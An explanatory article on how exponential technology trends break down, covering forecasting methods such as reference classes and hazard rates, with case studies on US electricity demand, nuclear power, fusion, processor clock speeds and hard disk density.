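# When exponential technology trends break down: historical cases and how to estimate the chance of a stall

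## What does it mean for an exponential trend to break down?

A quantity follows an exponential trend when it changes by a roughly constant percentage each year. In computing, the number of transistors on a chip, the price of storing data, and the energy needed for a calculation have all done so for decades. Other technologies followed exponential trends for a time and then slowed sharply or stopped improving, in some cases despite published forecasts that the trend would continue. Anyone who relies on a trend that is still going has reason to ask how likely it is to break down in the same way, and how soon.

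In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that every growing process eventually hits a physical or practical limit, but he objects to inferring that the end must be near. Growth that starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling follows an S-curve, or sigmoid. The slogan that all exponentials turn into sigmoids gives no date for the flattening.

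### Constant percentages and straight lines

A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 7% a year reaches 107 after one year, about 114.5 after two, 197 after ten and 387 after twenty. Its doubling time stays the same however large it gets, while the yearly gain rises from 7 units in the first year to about 50 in the thirtieth. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, Bartlett (1978) estimated the doubling time by dividing 70 by the yearly percentage. For 7% growth, this gives ten years, while the exact figure is 10.2.

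The 70 in Bartlett's rule comes from the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, and the rule becomes less accurate as growth gets faster. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives the average microprocessor 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is a factor of about 25 million, or 24.6 doublings in fifty years, one every 2.03 years. Growth averaged 41% a year, for which Bartlett's rule would give a doubling time of 1.7 years.

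On a logarithmic scale, equal distances up the axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the one from 200 to 400. Constant percentage growth therefore makes a straight line, and faster growth makes a steeper one. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, used such a scale in 1965 when he first plotted the number of components on a chip, with only a handful of data points (Our World in Data, *What is Moore's Law?*, 2023). A cost that falls by a constant percentage makes a downward-sloping straight line and has a halving time instead of a doubling time.

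A quantity that follows a straight line on an ordinary scale grows by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls and its growth is no longer exponential. One that starts at 100 and gains 7 units every year grows by 7% at first, but by only 3.5% once it has passed 200, about fourteen years later. World population had been growing linearly for at least half a century by 2018, according to Boucher (2018) in *The World’s Population Hasn’t Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century*.

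### Break, stall and pause

From here on, a break means a fall in the rate of improvement to less than half its earlier value, lasting at least five years. For the 7% trend, that means growth below 3.5%, which lengthens the doubling time from ten years to over twenty. A stall is a break in which improvement nearly stops. A pause is a break after which improvement returns to its earlier rate or close to it.

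People living through a stall cannot know whether it is temporary. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a collection of eleven data series by the technological forecasting group AI Impacts, includes the greatest altitude that any person has reached. That record did not change for 16 years after 1935, rose again until 1970, and then did not change for the next 53 years. Observers in 1950 and in 1985 would each have seen 15 years without a new record.

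Whether a trend counts as having broken down depends on four choices: the measure, the threshold, how long the slowdown must last, and the date from which the trend is counted. A hypothetical machine shows how much these choices matter. Its speed index is 100 in 1960 and grows by 3% a year until 1970, 10% a year until 1990, 4% a year until 1996, and 10% a year after that. The index reaches 134 in 1970, 904 in 1990 and 1,144 in 1996. The machine's price stays constant until 1990 and then falls by 3% a year.

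| What changes | Slowdown of 1990–1996 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: speed, less than half, five years, trend dated from 1970 | 4% a year against a limit of 5%, for six years | Break (and a pause, since 10% returns) |
| Measure: speed per pound of price | 7.2% a year against a limit of 5% | No break |
| Threshold: less than a quarter of the earlier rate | 4% a year against a limit of 2.5% | No break |
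| Duration: at least ten years | Six years | No break |
| Starting date: 1960 | 4% a year against a limit of 3.8% | No break |

The starting date is the easiest choice to overlook. Ten slow years at the beginning lower the average growth from 1960 to 1990 to 7.6% a year. Half of that is 3.8%, and growth during the slowdown was just above it. The starting date also determines a trend's age, which matters for any method that uses age to estimate how much longer a trend will last. Alexander says that most people date the current era of AI progress from 2019 "sort of arbitrarily", when 2017 would work as well.

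Real collections involve the same decisions. AI Impacts identified 18 plateaus by looking for visible changes in the data, without statistical analysis. The shortest four lasted exactly five years, so a ten-year minimum would remove them. The total also includes two slowdowns in particle accelerator energy, although AI Impacts notes that progress there never stopped. The group counts bridge spans from 1900, though its data go back to 1800, because the later records are more likely to be complete. These decisions are defensible, but different ones could have produced a different number of breaks from the same eleven series.

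The quantity with the best data is also often a proxy for the one people care about, which makes a breakdown harder to identify. Our World in Data points out that computer users want speed and low cost, not transistors themselves. The trend in transistor counts can therefore break while the trends in speed and cost continue.

### When is a break unexpected?

Forecasters can learn the most from breaks that informed people did not expect. These are hard to identify from memory. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) warns of the hindsight fallacy, a tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was. After a trend ends, its limits seem more obvious than they were, so the people who missed them seem careless.

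A break can therefore count as unexpected only if a dated forecast, published beforehand, said the trend would continue past that point. Moore's article of April 1965 is a good example. He named the quantity and its growth rate, and he expected that rate to hold "for at least 10 years". By this test, a break in 1970 would have been unexpected, but a break in 1980 would have been unexpected only if someone had since published a longer forecast.

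Counting trends that everyone knew were near their limits would make surprise breaks look more common than they are. For example, engineers can calculate the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that an engine working between two given temperatures can turn into work, so they can expect improvement to slow as a design approaches it. Such a slowdown is weak evidence about a trend with no such ceiling in sight. It would also be a mistake to exclude a case just because its limit seems obvious today. Alexander suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out in advance that ramjets, a type of jet engine, top out at around 3,500 km/h. That may be true, but the case should be excluded only if engineers of the time published that limit.

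One weakness of the test is that it requires only one informed forecast that the trend would continue, and someone has usually predicted the end of a famous trend too. The test also excludes obscure trends for which nobody published a forecast. Finally, a published forecast may not reflect what its author believed. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, a study of cost forecasts for large transport projects, Flyvbjerg (2006) distinguishes optimism bias, which is honest self-deception, from strategic misrepresentation, where promoters shade the figures to win approval. Both can distort the forecasts in a manufacturer's roadmap.

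### The inside view and the outside view

Most people who want to know whether a trend will last start with its particulars, such as the state of the engineering, the funding and the obstacles ahead. Kahneman and Tversky called this the internal approach, which uses singular information, or evidence about the case at hand. Their external approach uses distributional information, or the record of how similar cases turned out. These approaches are now called the inside view and the outside view. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Dan Lovallo recalls coining those names with Kahneman around 1993. In their 1993 paper, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, they attributed over-optimistic forecasts to the habit of anchoring predictions on plans and scenarios.

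The inside view errs towards optimism partly because people overlook how small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky argued that intuition does not add up small risks this way, and they called the resulting underestimates of time and cost the planning fallacy. Forecasts of an exponential trend are open to the same error when the trend needs many things to keep going right.

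Flyvbjerg retells the standard illustration, which comes from Kahneman's own experience. A team writing a new school curriculum in Israel guessed that it would need between 18 and 30 months. One member, an expert in the field, knew how comparable teams had fared but did not use that knowledge until someone pressed him for it. He said that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He could think of no reason why his own team should do better. The team took eight years to finish.

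Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. Following Flyvbjerg's steps, a forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. For British roads, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues used 172 completed projects, 80% of which had overrun their budgets by no more than 32%. A planner who will accept a 20% risk of overrun should therefore add 32% to the estimate, raising £100 million to £132 million. The procedure was first used in practice in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup added 57%, based on rail data, to the £255 million base cost of Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 and arrived at £400 million. The promoter had budgeted about £320 million. As of *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the most expensive project to use the procedure was London's £16 billion Crossrail.

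Flyvbjerg claims that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate when forecasters apply both with equal skill. His strongest evidence is that the errors it is meant to correct were large and persistent. Rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, and cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He was writing two years after the Edinburgh review, before there was a final cost to compare with the adjusted estimate. Kahneman and Tversky offered their procedures in 1977 as suggestions that nobody had yet systematically evaluated.

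One way to estimate the chance that an exponential technology trend will break down is to count how many comparable past trends broke within a given time. The comparable trends are the reference class, and the share that broke is the base rate. If 5 of 20 comparable trends broke within ten years, the base rate of a break over ten years is 25%.

Such a figure gives forecasters a starting point and helps them avoid wild guesses, but they can't use it to identify which of the 20 trends will break. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable class is hard to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. People also disagree about which past trends belong in the class. AI Impacts had only eleven data series, compared with Flyvbjerg's 172 road projects, and its technologies, which included tractors and superconductors, had much less in common than roads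 do.

Knowledge of the particular case still counts. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says that an unbiased inside view should either match the outside view or come with clear evidence of why the risk differs. Kahneman and Tversky had a formula for combining the two views. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind average 4,000, and the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. They convert the 80% into a predictability score, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and move that fraction of the way from the average to the editor's estimate, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. An engineer's opinion about how long a trend will last deserves a similar adjustment, but the fraction is harder to estimate because few engineers have predicted the end of enough trends to have a score.

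### The chance per year, and the causes nobody listed

A hazard rate, the chance per year that a trend still running will break, helps when the base rate covers ten years but the question is about the next three. Engineers use the same idea for equipment. Electropedia, an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines it as the probability of failure within a short interval, given no failure so far, divided by the interval's length as that length shrinks to zero.

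With a hazard rate of 5% a year, a trend has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of lasting five years, and so a 23% chance of breaking in that time. Over ten years, the chance of a break is 40%. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the general form of the continuous version. For a constant rate h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), which makes the chance of a break within five years 22%. A constant rate means that a trend's age doesn't affect its chance of breaking in the next year. This may not hold for technology trends, because the rate could rise as a trend nears a limit, or fall if fragile trends break early and leave the sturdy ones.

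Dividing the number of breaks in past cases by the total years the trends ran gives an estimate of the yearly rate. For example, if ten trends ran for a combined 200 years and eight of them broke, the estimate is 4% a year. The total should include the years from the two trends that haven't broken. If each of those has run for 30 years, leaving them out would cut the total to 140 years and raise the estimate to 5.7%.

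Some breaks come from unknown unknowns, causes that no forecaster has considered when the forecast is made. A shortage that analysts already debate is not an unknown unknown, even if its odds are uncertain. Kahneman and Tversky observed that experts tend to assume normal conditions without saying so, and leave out war, depression or sabotage. In the studies they cite, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but it typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time.

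The outside view partly accounts for unforeseen causes of a breakdown, because a count of past breaks includes those whose causes no one had thought of beforehand. However, the count cannot include a kind of cause that has never ended a trend, and it may overstate dangers that have since gone away.

These terms make the question specific enough to work on. If a trend has been running for some years, what is the chance that it breaks within the next few?

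## Which trends broke because of cost, demand or policy?

An exponential trend can break while its technology still has room to improve, because customers need less of it, the next step costs too much, or governments change the rules. Such causes slowed US electricity demand, nuclear power and fusion research. Official forecasts for the first two show how far informed people misjudged the future and how slowly they corrected themselves.

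### US electricity demand

US electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until 1973, so utilities had to start building before new demand arrived. At that rate, a company that needs ten years to plan and build a power station has to prepare for about twice its current demand.

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body that monitors whether electricity supply will meet demand, published demand projections every year from 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) reports that these proved too high and that NERC lowered its projected growth rate every year. On a single chart, the projections spread out like the ribs of a fan.

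So many revisions in the same direction suggest that the forecasters learned too little from each disappointment. The ten yearly projections from 1974 to 1983 give nine revisions. If each forecast used all the information available, the next revision would be about as likely to go up as down, and the chance of nine cuts in a row would be about 1 in 512.

Growth averaged between 2% and 3% a year for the rest of the century, below the 3.5% that marks a break in a 7% trend. After ten years of growth at 2.5%, a utility that had kept planning for 7% growth would have prepared for 54% more demand than it got. NERC cut its projections every year, which kept the later ones below the old trend, but they were still too high.

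National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* used hindcasting to examine the projections of 1974 to 1983. It suggests that the industry may have been optimistic because it did not anticipate an economic slowdown, and because forecasters either did not expect higher electricity prices to last or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them.

Those two mistakes about price can produce similar forecasts. Suppose the price rises by 50% for good, and demand eventually falls by about 0.8% for each 1% increase in price. Demand then ends up 28% lower than it would have been. A forecaster who is right about how customers respond but expects the price to come back down will predict no lasting fall. Another who expects the price to stay high but assumes that demand falls by only 0.2% for each 1% increase will predict a fall of 8%. Both forecasts of demand are much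 too high, and nobody could tell from the error alone which assumption was wrong.

Nelson and colleagues asked whether forecasters should have done better, and compared NERC's projections with benchmark forecasts from simple models. This is a fairer test than comparing the projections with what actually happened, since even the best possible forecast can miss. The researchers described their answers as partial.

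NERC published its first projection after growth had already slowed, so the fan of projections is evidence that forecasters were slow to recognise the break, not that they failed to predict it. In 1974, forecasters could reasonably have mistaken a single bad year after an oil shock for a pause. Each further year of slow growth made that interpretation less reasonable, yet NERC was still cutting its projected growth rate a decade later.

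Critics have also accused NERC of the opposite error, consistently underestimating growth. A correspondent in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Letters to the Editor* disputed an article that made this claim, pointing out that NERC's projections assume average temperatures at the time of peak demand, while reported peaks depend on the actual weather. A hot summer can therefore make a sound forecast look too low. One year's miss is weak evidence of bias, but weather cannot explain a decade of errors in the same direction.

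US electricity use has never returned to sustained 7% growth, and it hardly grew at all for about fifteen years from the mid-2000s. NERC's forecasters apparently did not foresee the cause, since the consultants call the slowdown "unanticipated" and the prices "unexpected". The consultants do not say whether anyone outside the industry foresaw it.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear capacity grew much faster than electricity demand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put world capacity at about 7 gigawatts (GW) in 1965 (a large reactor produces about 1 GW) and 20 GW in 1970, and projected 92 GW by 1975. That implied growth of 29% a year from 1965 to 1975, or a doubling every 2.7 years. The IAEA projected 250 GW by 1980, or growth of 22% a year from 1975, so it already allowed for some slowing.

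US utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had reason to think its forecasts were too cautious. In 1962 it had projected 40 GW of nuclear capacity by 1980, but by the end of March 1974 it counted 26 GW with operating licences and another 52 GW under construction, nearly twice the projection in total.

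The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972) is the forecast that best fits the test for an unexpected break. Published in December 1972, before the oil shock, it projected between 825 and 1,500 GW of US nuclear capacity by 2000. The commission's next forecast, *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000* (1974), raised the lowest figure to 850 GW, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. NASA's *Power Produced by Nuclear Fission Reactors* (1974) put nuclear power's share of US electricity at about 5% and repeated an estimate that it would match or overtake fossil fuels by 2000.

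The United States had about 100 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, less than an eighth of the lowest figure in the 1972 forecast and a fifteenth of the highest. To reach the lowest figure, 850 GW, capacity would have had to grow by 14% a year from the 26 GW of early 1974, but it grew by about 5%. The reactors already on the books in March 1974, including 109 that utilities had ordered but not begun to build, totaled 198 GW, about twice the capacity that existed in 2000.

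Nuclear power fell short of forecasts partly because growth in electricity demand slowed. Demand would have grown sixfold between 1973 and 2000 at 7% a year, but only doubled at 2.5%. If the 1972 forecast assumed the faster rate, slower demand alone would have cut its low figure from 825 GW to about 260 GW, even with nuclear power's expected share unchanged. This rough calculation suggests that slower demand explains much of the shortfall, though a large part had other causes. The breaks in electricity demand and nuclear power are therefore not independent.

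Costs explain much of the rest. Engineers usually expect each doubling of a technology's total production to lower its cost by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate. One set of international guidelines assumes a rate of 6% for new reactor designs once 8 GW exist, so three doublings would make a plant 17% cheaper. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated a learning rate of −115% from 107 US plants, which means that each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost of a plant by 2.15. At that rate, three doublings make a plant about ten times as expensive.

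An average over all reactors could hide falling costs within individual designs, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8 GW of US capacity. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. But plants of the same design were not exactly alike, so this does not show what would happen if a company built the same plant over and over.

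Those figures are overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant had been built in a single night. Including interest makes the increase larger, because interest rose from about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s to about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. At those shares, a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would have cost about $1.5 billion in total if begun in the mid-1960s and about $2.9 billion if begun in the mid-1970s.

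Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in reactors' overnight costs between 1976 and 1987. A government database of the time lists the causes as new safety rules, designs that kept changing in response to them, rework and low morale. Over the same years, the amount of steel that construction workers installed per hour fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%. In interviews, workers reported being unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and clashes between crews.

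Researchers still dispute how much of this was due to safety regulation. For the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident, Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 directly to safety checks that interfered with construction. They note that safety also influenced design changes and other delays, so regulation's full share is probably higher. The estimate also does little to explain the cost increases of the 1970s, because about 80% of the containment building's increase came after 1987, when a new design required much thicker steel, and the building's direct cost was only 3–4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987.

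The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to more regulation and a long gap in construction. The accident cannot have started the break, because costs were already rising and official forecasts were already falling.

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear costs have to rise as countries build more plants. Arnulf Grubler called the French programme "a case of negative learning by doing" in the title of his 2010 study. Eash-Gates and colleagues prefer "worsening despite doing". They argue that the experience of building plants didn't cause problems such as falling morale, though it failed to offset them. If they are right, better management could stop costs from rising.

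International comparisons give their view some support. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus as evidence that cost trends differ between countries. Other studies they cite found stable costs in Japan between 1980 and 2011, and lower costs in France when the same firm built several plants of one model. But independently verified figures from China, Japan and South Korea are scarce.

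Forecasters accepted the slowdown in stages. In 1975 the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the AEC's research, cut the low forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 from 850 to 625 GW, still more than six times what the country would have. At the end of the 1970s, *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, a report to Congress by the government's auditors at the GAO, still included growth on the current trend until 2000, but as one of several widely different possibilities. Even in 2020, some forecasters in industry and government agencies were still predicting that later plants would be cheaper than the first.

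US nuclear capacity is still close to 100 GW. Nuclear power's share of US electricity peaked at 23% in 1995 and was about 20% in 2019. When Eash-Gates and colleagues were writing, only two projects had begun construction since the 1990s. The owners of one, in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The estimated cost of the other, the Vogtle expansion in Georgia, had by then risen from $14 billion to $25 billion. Both of Vogtle's new reactors have since started up.

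There was some warning of the cost problem in the 1960s, when the reactor makers Westinghouse and General Electric sold plants at fixed prices and ran into large unexpected costs. The AEC could have taken this as evidence that nobody yet knew what a plant would cost. But the same sales had helped turn nuclear power from a series of demonstration projects into an industry, so it was easy to see the losses as the price of entering a new market.

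### The fusion triple product

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen, in an extremely hot gas called a plasma. In 1955 the British engineer J. D. Lawson worked out how hot and dense the plasma must be, and how long it must hold its heat, for a fusion device to produce more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. Physicists multiply temperature, density and confinement time to get the triple product. Confinement time measures how well the plasma keeps its heat, not how long the experiment lasts.

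*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) collects triple products from decades of published experiments, and *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) updates the data. The longest run of records comes from tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold plasma with magnetic fields. The T-3 tokamak reached 2.0 × 10¹⁶ kiloelectronvolt-seconds per cubic metre in 1969, Alcator C reached 1.2 × 10²⁰ in 1984, and TFTR reached 7.9 × 10²⁰ in February 1995. No tokamak in the 2025 update has a higher value.

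These records, together with the projection for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, give the following growth rates:

| Period | From | To | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1984 | T-3 | Alcator C | 79% | 1.2 years |
| 1984–1995 | Alcator C | TFTR | 19% | 4 years |
| 1995–2039 | TFTR | ITER, if it performs as projected | 5% | 14 years |

Progress therefore broke twice. After 1984, growth fell to less than half its earlier rate, although new records continued for another decade. After 1995, progress stalled. The average growth of 50% a year from 1969 to 1995 does not show the first break.

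The choice of measure affects which device holds the record. ITER's *Fusion Energy* credits Japan's JT-60 with the highest triple product of any device, while Wurzel and Hsu put TFTR well ahead. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each side calculates confinement time while a plasma is still warming up. Suppose a plasma stores 10 megajoules and receives 20 megawatts of heating, of which 5 megawatts are still raising its temperature. The JT-60 team's method divides the stored energy by only the 15 megawatts that escape and gives 0.67 seconds. Wurzel and Hsu's method divides it by all 20 and gives 0.5 seconds. The choice hardly affects the date of the stall, because JT-60's best results also come from the 1990s.

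A higher triple product does not always mean more energy. TFTR's record triple product depended on an exceptionally high temperature, above the range where the measure is most useful, and fusion power in that experiment was only 16% of the heating power. In 1997 the European tokamak JET reached 63%, the highest share for any tokamak, with a triple product about 40% lower. Progress towards useful energy therefore continued for two years after the triple product stopped rising.

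Wurzel and Hsu report that the slowdown in fusion progress is commonly attributed to the price of the machines. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser fusion laboratory in California, cost $3.5 billion, and ITER's cost exceeds $25 billion. At such prices, governments build few machines and wait a long time for each. ITER's member countries also redirected or modified their own tokamak programmes from the 2000s onwards. JET's experiments of 2021 and 2023 tested ways of running ITER and were not designed to set triple-product records, though they did set records for the total energy released in one experiment, with 59 and then 69 megajoules.

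The explanation is plausible, but Wurzel and Hsu did not test it. Cost is also hard to separate from technical difficulty, because a machine that is harder to build costs more. Wurzel and Hsu found that various kinds of fusion device improve quickly at first and slow down as they approach breakeven, where the energy released equals the energy supplied. This suggests the physics and engineering were getting harder too. But ITER is projected to reach about nine times TFTR's record, so at least its designers do not think tokamaks have reached their limit.

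Wurzel and Hsu give expected dates for individual machines but no old forecast that the triple product would keep growing at its earlier rate. Without such a forecast, the fusion stall does not meet the test for an unexpected break. It is also impossible to say how long forecasters took to accept the stall, and hard to judge whether anyone foresaw the effect of cost. Both ITER and SPARC, a privately funded US tokamak, fell further behind schedule between the two papers. As of August 2025, Wurzel and Hsu expected results from SPARC in 2027 and from ITER in 2039.

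Laser fusion has meanwhile passed breakeven. In December 2022, NIF produced 1.5 times as much fusion energy as its lasers delivered to the target, and in April 2025 it produced 4.13 times as much. NIF does not yet produce net power, because the lasers draw far more energy from the grid than they deliver. The triple product would not have shown this progress, because it falls slightly in NIF's best experiments. Once the fuel ignites, it flies apart sooner, and the shorter confinement time lowers the triple product even as the energy released goes up.

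### The three cases compared

| Trend | Length | Forecast | Cause | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity demand, about 7% a year | Decades, until 1973 | NERC's yearly projections from 1974, all too high | Slower economy and higher prices | Not by NERC |
| Nuclear capacity, about 29% a year worldwide | About ten years from 1965 | AEC, 1972: 825–1,500 GW in the US by 2000, against about 100 GW in the event | Slower demand, rising construction costs and, in part, regulation | Not by the AEC, though reactor makers had already met unexpected costs |
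| Tokamak triple product, 79% a year and then 19% | 15 years to the first break, 26 to the stall | Dates for individual machines only | Probably the cost of larger machines, along with technical difficulty | Unclear |

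## Which trends broke because of technical limits?

Processors and disks both fell off their earlier growth trends in the 2000s because engineers ran into physical limits, even though customers still wanted faster processors and larger disks. Engineers had known about some of these limits for decades but did not know when they would begin to matter. The growth of the world's largest supercomputers slowed a few years later, partly for the same reasons.

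### Processor clock speed

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. Intel's 8088 processor of 1979 ran at 5 megahertz, or 5 million steps a second. By 2004 Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), or 3.8 billion steps a second, as Gruener reported in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. That is a 760-fold increase in 25 years, or 30% a year, which doubles the speed every 2.6 years.

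Smaller transistors made much of this possible. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described how to shrink a transistor without making the chip run hotter, a method that engineers now call Dennard scaling. HEPiX's *Processor Trends* (2024), a set of slides by computing specialists in physics research, gives the effects for any scale factor. Suppose a manufacturer makes every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller and lowers its voltage by the same factor:

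1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
2. Each transistor switches 1.4 times as fast, so the clock can speed up by that much.
3. Each switch takes a little over a third of the energy. The energy depends on the transistor's capacitance, which falls by a factor of 1.4, and on the square of the voltage, which halves.
4. A transistor that switches 1.4 times as often, at that energy, uses half as much power as before.
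5. Twice as many transistors at half the power each leave the power per unit of area unchanged.

AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*, from around 2000, forecast that Pentium 4 designs would reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years. The estimate was the review site's own, but it relied on a manufacturing process that Intel planned for 2005 and on a supply of about 0.85 volts. It was also higher than the long-run trend implied. The Pentium 4 went on sale at 1.5 GHz in late 2000, and growth of 30% a year would have taken it to 5.6 GHz by late 2005.

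In early 2003, Intel unveiled a design called Tejas, which it planned to launch the next year at 7 GHz or more, according to TechSpot. *The Microarchitecture of the Intel Pentium 4 Processor on 90nm Technology* (2004) explains that Intel engineers had lengthened the Pentium 4's pipeline, dividing each instruction into more, shorter steps, so that the chip could run at higher frequencies.

Intel cancelled its Tejas processor in May 2004 because of heat and power consumption. An early sample running at 2.8 GHz was rated at 150 watts, compared with 84 watts for a Pentium 4 at the same speed. In October, Intel dropped its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4. The Register (2004) reported that the company would stay at 3.8 GHz for the foreseeable future and put more effort into dual-core chips, which contain two processors.

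The underlying problem was that engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a small current even when it is off. To switch quickly at a lower supply voltage, it must also turn on at a lower voltage, and leakage grows exponentially as that threshold falls, by a factor of roughly ten or more for each tenth of a volt. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports that current also leaked through the insulating layer inside each transistor once that layer was less than seven atoms thick, and puts the practical minimum voltage at about 1 volt.

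Dennard scaling works only if voltage falls as transistors shrink. If a manufacturer shrinks transistors by a factor of 1.4 and raises the clock speed to match but keeps the voltage constant, power per unit of area doubles. At the old clock speed, it still rises by 40%. Even small differences in voltage matter, since a switch takes twice as much energy at 1.2 volts as at the 0.85 volts that AnandTech had expected.

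Intel accepted the break within months. A spokesman told The Register that the company had been moving away from clock speed for two or three years, but Intel had unveiled Tejas only about a year and a half earlier. Other sources date the end of the trend slightly later, to around 2005 in Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) and to 2007 in *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*.

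Clock speed has stalled since 2004. The fastest desktop processors can now briefly reach about 6 GHz, which is growth of about 2% a year. Many large machines use slower clocks to save power. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2026, runs at 1.55 GHz, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

Transistor counts kept rising after 2004. Under Moore's law, in its usual form, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At the long-run average rate, the count would have grown about 330-fold between 2004 and 2021. In 2007 manufacturers replaced the leaking insulating layer with a new material, which let them keep shrinking transistors but did not restore the old gains in speed. A forecaster tracking clock speed would therefore have seen a 25-year trend stop in 2004, but would have seen no break in transistor counts.

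Computer users got only part of the benefit of the extra transistors. Manufacturers used them to put more processors, or cores, on each chip, but a program runs faster only if it can divide its work among the cores. If 90% of a program's work can be split up, going from two cores to four makes it 1.7 times as fast, while doubling the clock speed would make it twice as fast. Even with unlimited cores, it would run at most ten times as fast as on one.

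### Hard disk density

A hard disk stores data as tiny magnetised regions on spinning platters, and its areal density is the number of bits per square inch. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* (2005), named after the engineer Mark Kryder, made the growth of this density famous. The Register (2014) repeats the magazine's figure of a 50-million-fold increase and spreads it over 41 years, which gives 54% a year. But IBM introduced the first disk drive in 1956, so the increase to 2005 took 49 years and averaged 44% a year.

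Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* defines the law as a thousandfold increase in storage density every 10.5 years, or 93% a year. It reports that growth had been only 30% to 40% over the previous three years. Measured against the 93% rate, the trend had already broken.

In 2009 Kryder and Chang Soo Kim projected that hard drive density would grow about 40% a year until 2020, a 40-fold increase in eleven years. Kryder expected a 2.5-inch drive, the size used in laptops, to hold more than 40 terabytes (TB) on two platters by then. In 2014 such drives typically held 0.5 TB per platter. Density would have had to grow 85% a year to reach 20 TB per platter by 2020, and The Register concluded that this would not happen.

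The storage industry's Advanced Storage Technology Consortium still projected growth of 30% a year and 100 TB drives by 2025, according to AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014).

In 2020 the largest drives for data centres held 20 TB, according to TechTarget's *Enterprise HDDs hit 20 TB, boost throughput in 2020*. This was half the capacity Kryder had expected, even though the drives were physically larger than the laptop model he had in mind and had several times as many platters. Some of their capacity came from adding platters. Tom's Hardware's *As HDDs gain capacity their areal density barely growth* describes an increase from seven to nine platters in the largest models, which raises capacity by 29% without increasing density.

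Two roadmaps give a rough estimate of how far growth slowed. The consortium's projection implies a density of 0.7 to 1 terabit per square inch in 2014. A later roadmap from the engineering association IEEE, summarised in Slashdot's *60TB Hard Drives Arriving in 2028, According To Industry Roadmap*, projected 2 terabits in 2025. Even if manufacturers met that target, density grew by only 6.5% to 10% a year in between, which is below the 20% threshold at which a 40% trend counts as broken.

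The main physical obstacle to higher density is heat. Each bit occupies a group of magnetic grains, which must shrink as density rises. If the grains are too small, ordinary thermal motion can flip their magnetisation and erase the data. Manufacturers can use a material that holds its magnetisation more firmly, but then the recording head's magnetic field is too weak to write on it. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) solves this by using a laser to warm a tiny spot just before writing. The spot holds the data firmly once it cools.

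HAMR took much longer to bring to market than manufacturers had expected. In 2013 Seagate projected its first HAMR drives for 2014, and in 2016 it planned to ship them in 2017. Buyers were still waiting in 2020, and Seagate did not launch its 30 TB models until January 2024. Without HAMR, manufacturers had to seek further capacity gains from older methods, such as partly overlapping the data tracks.

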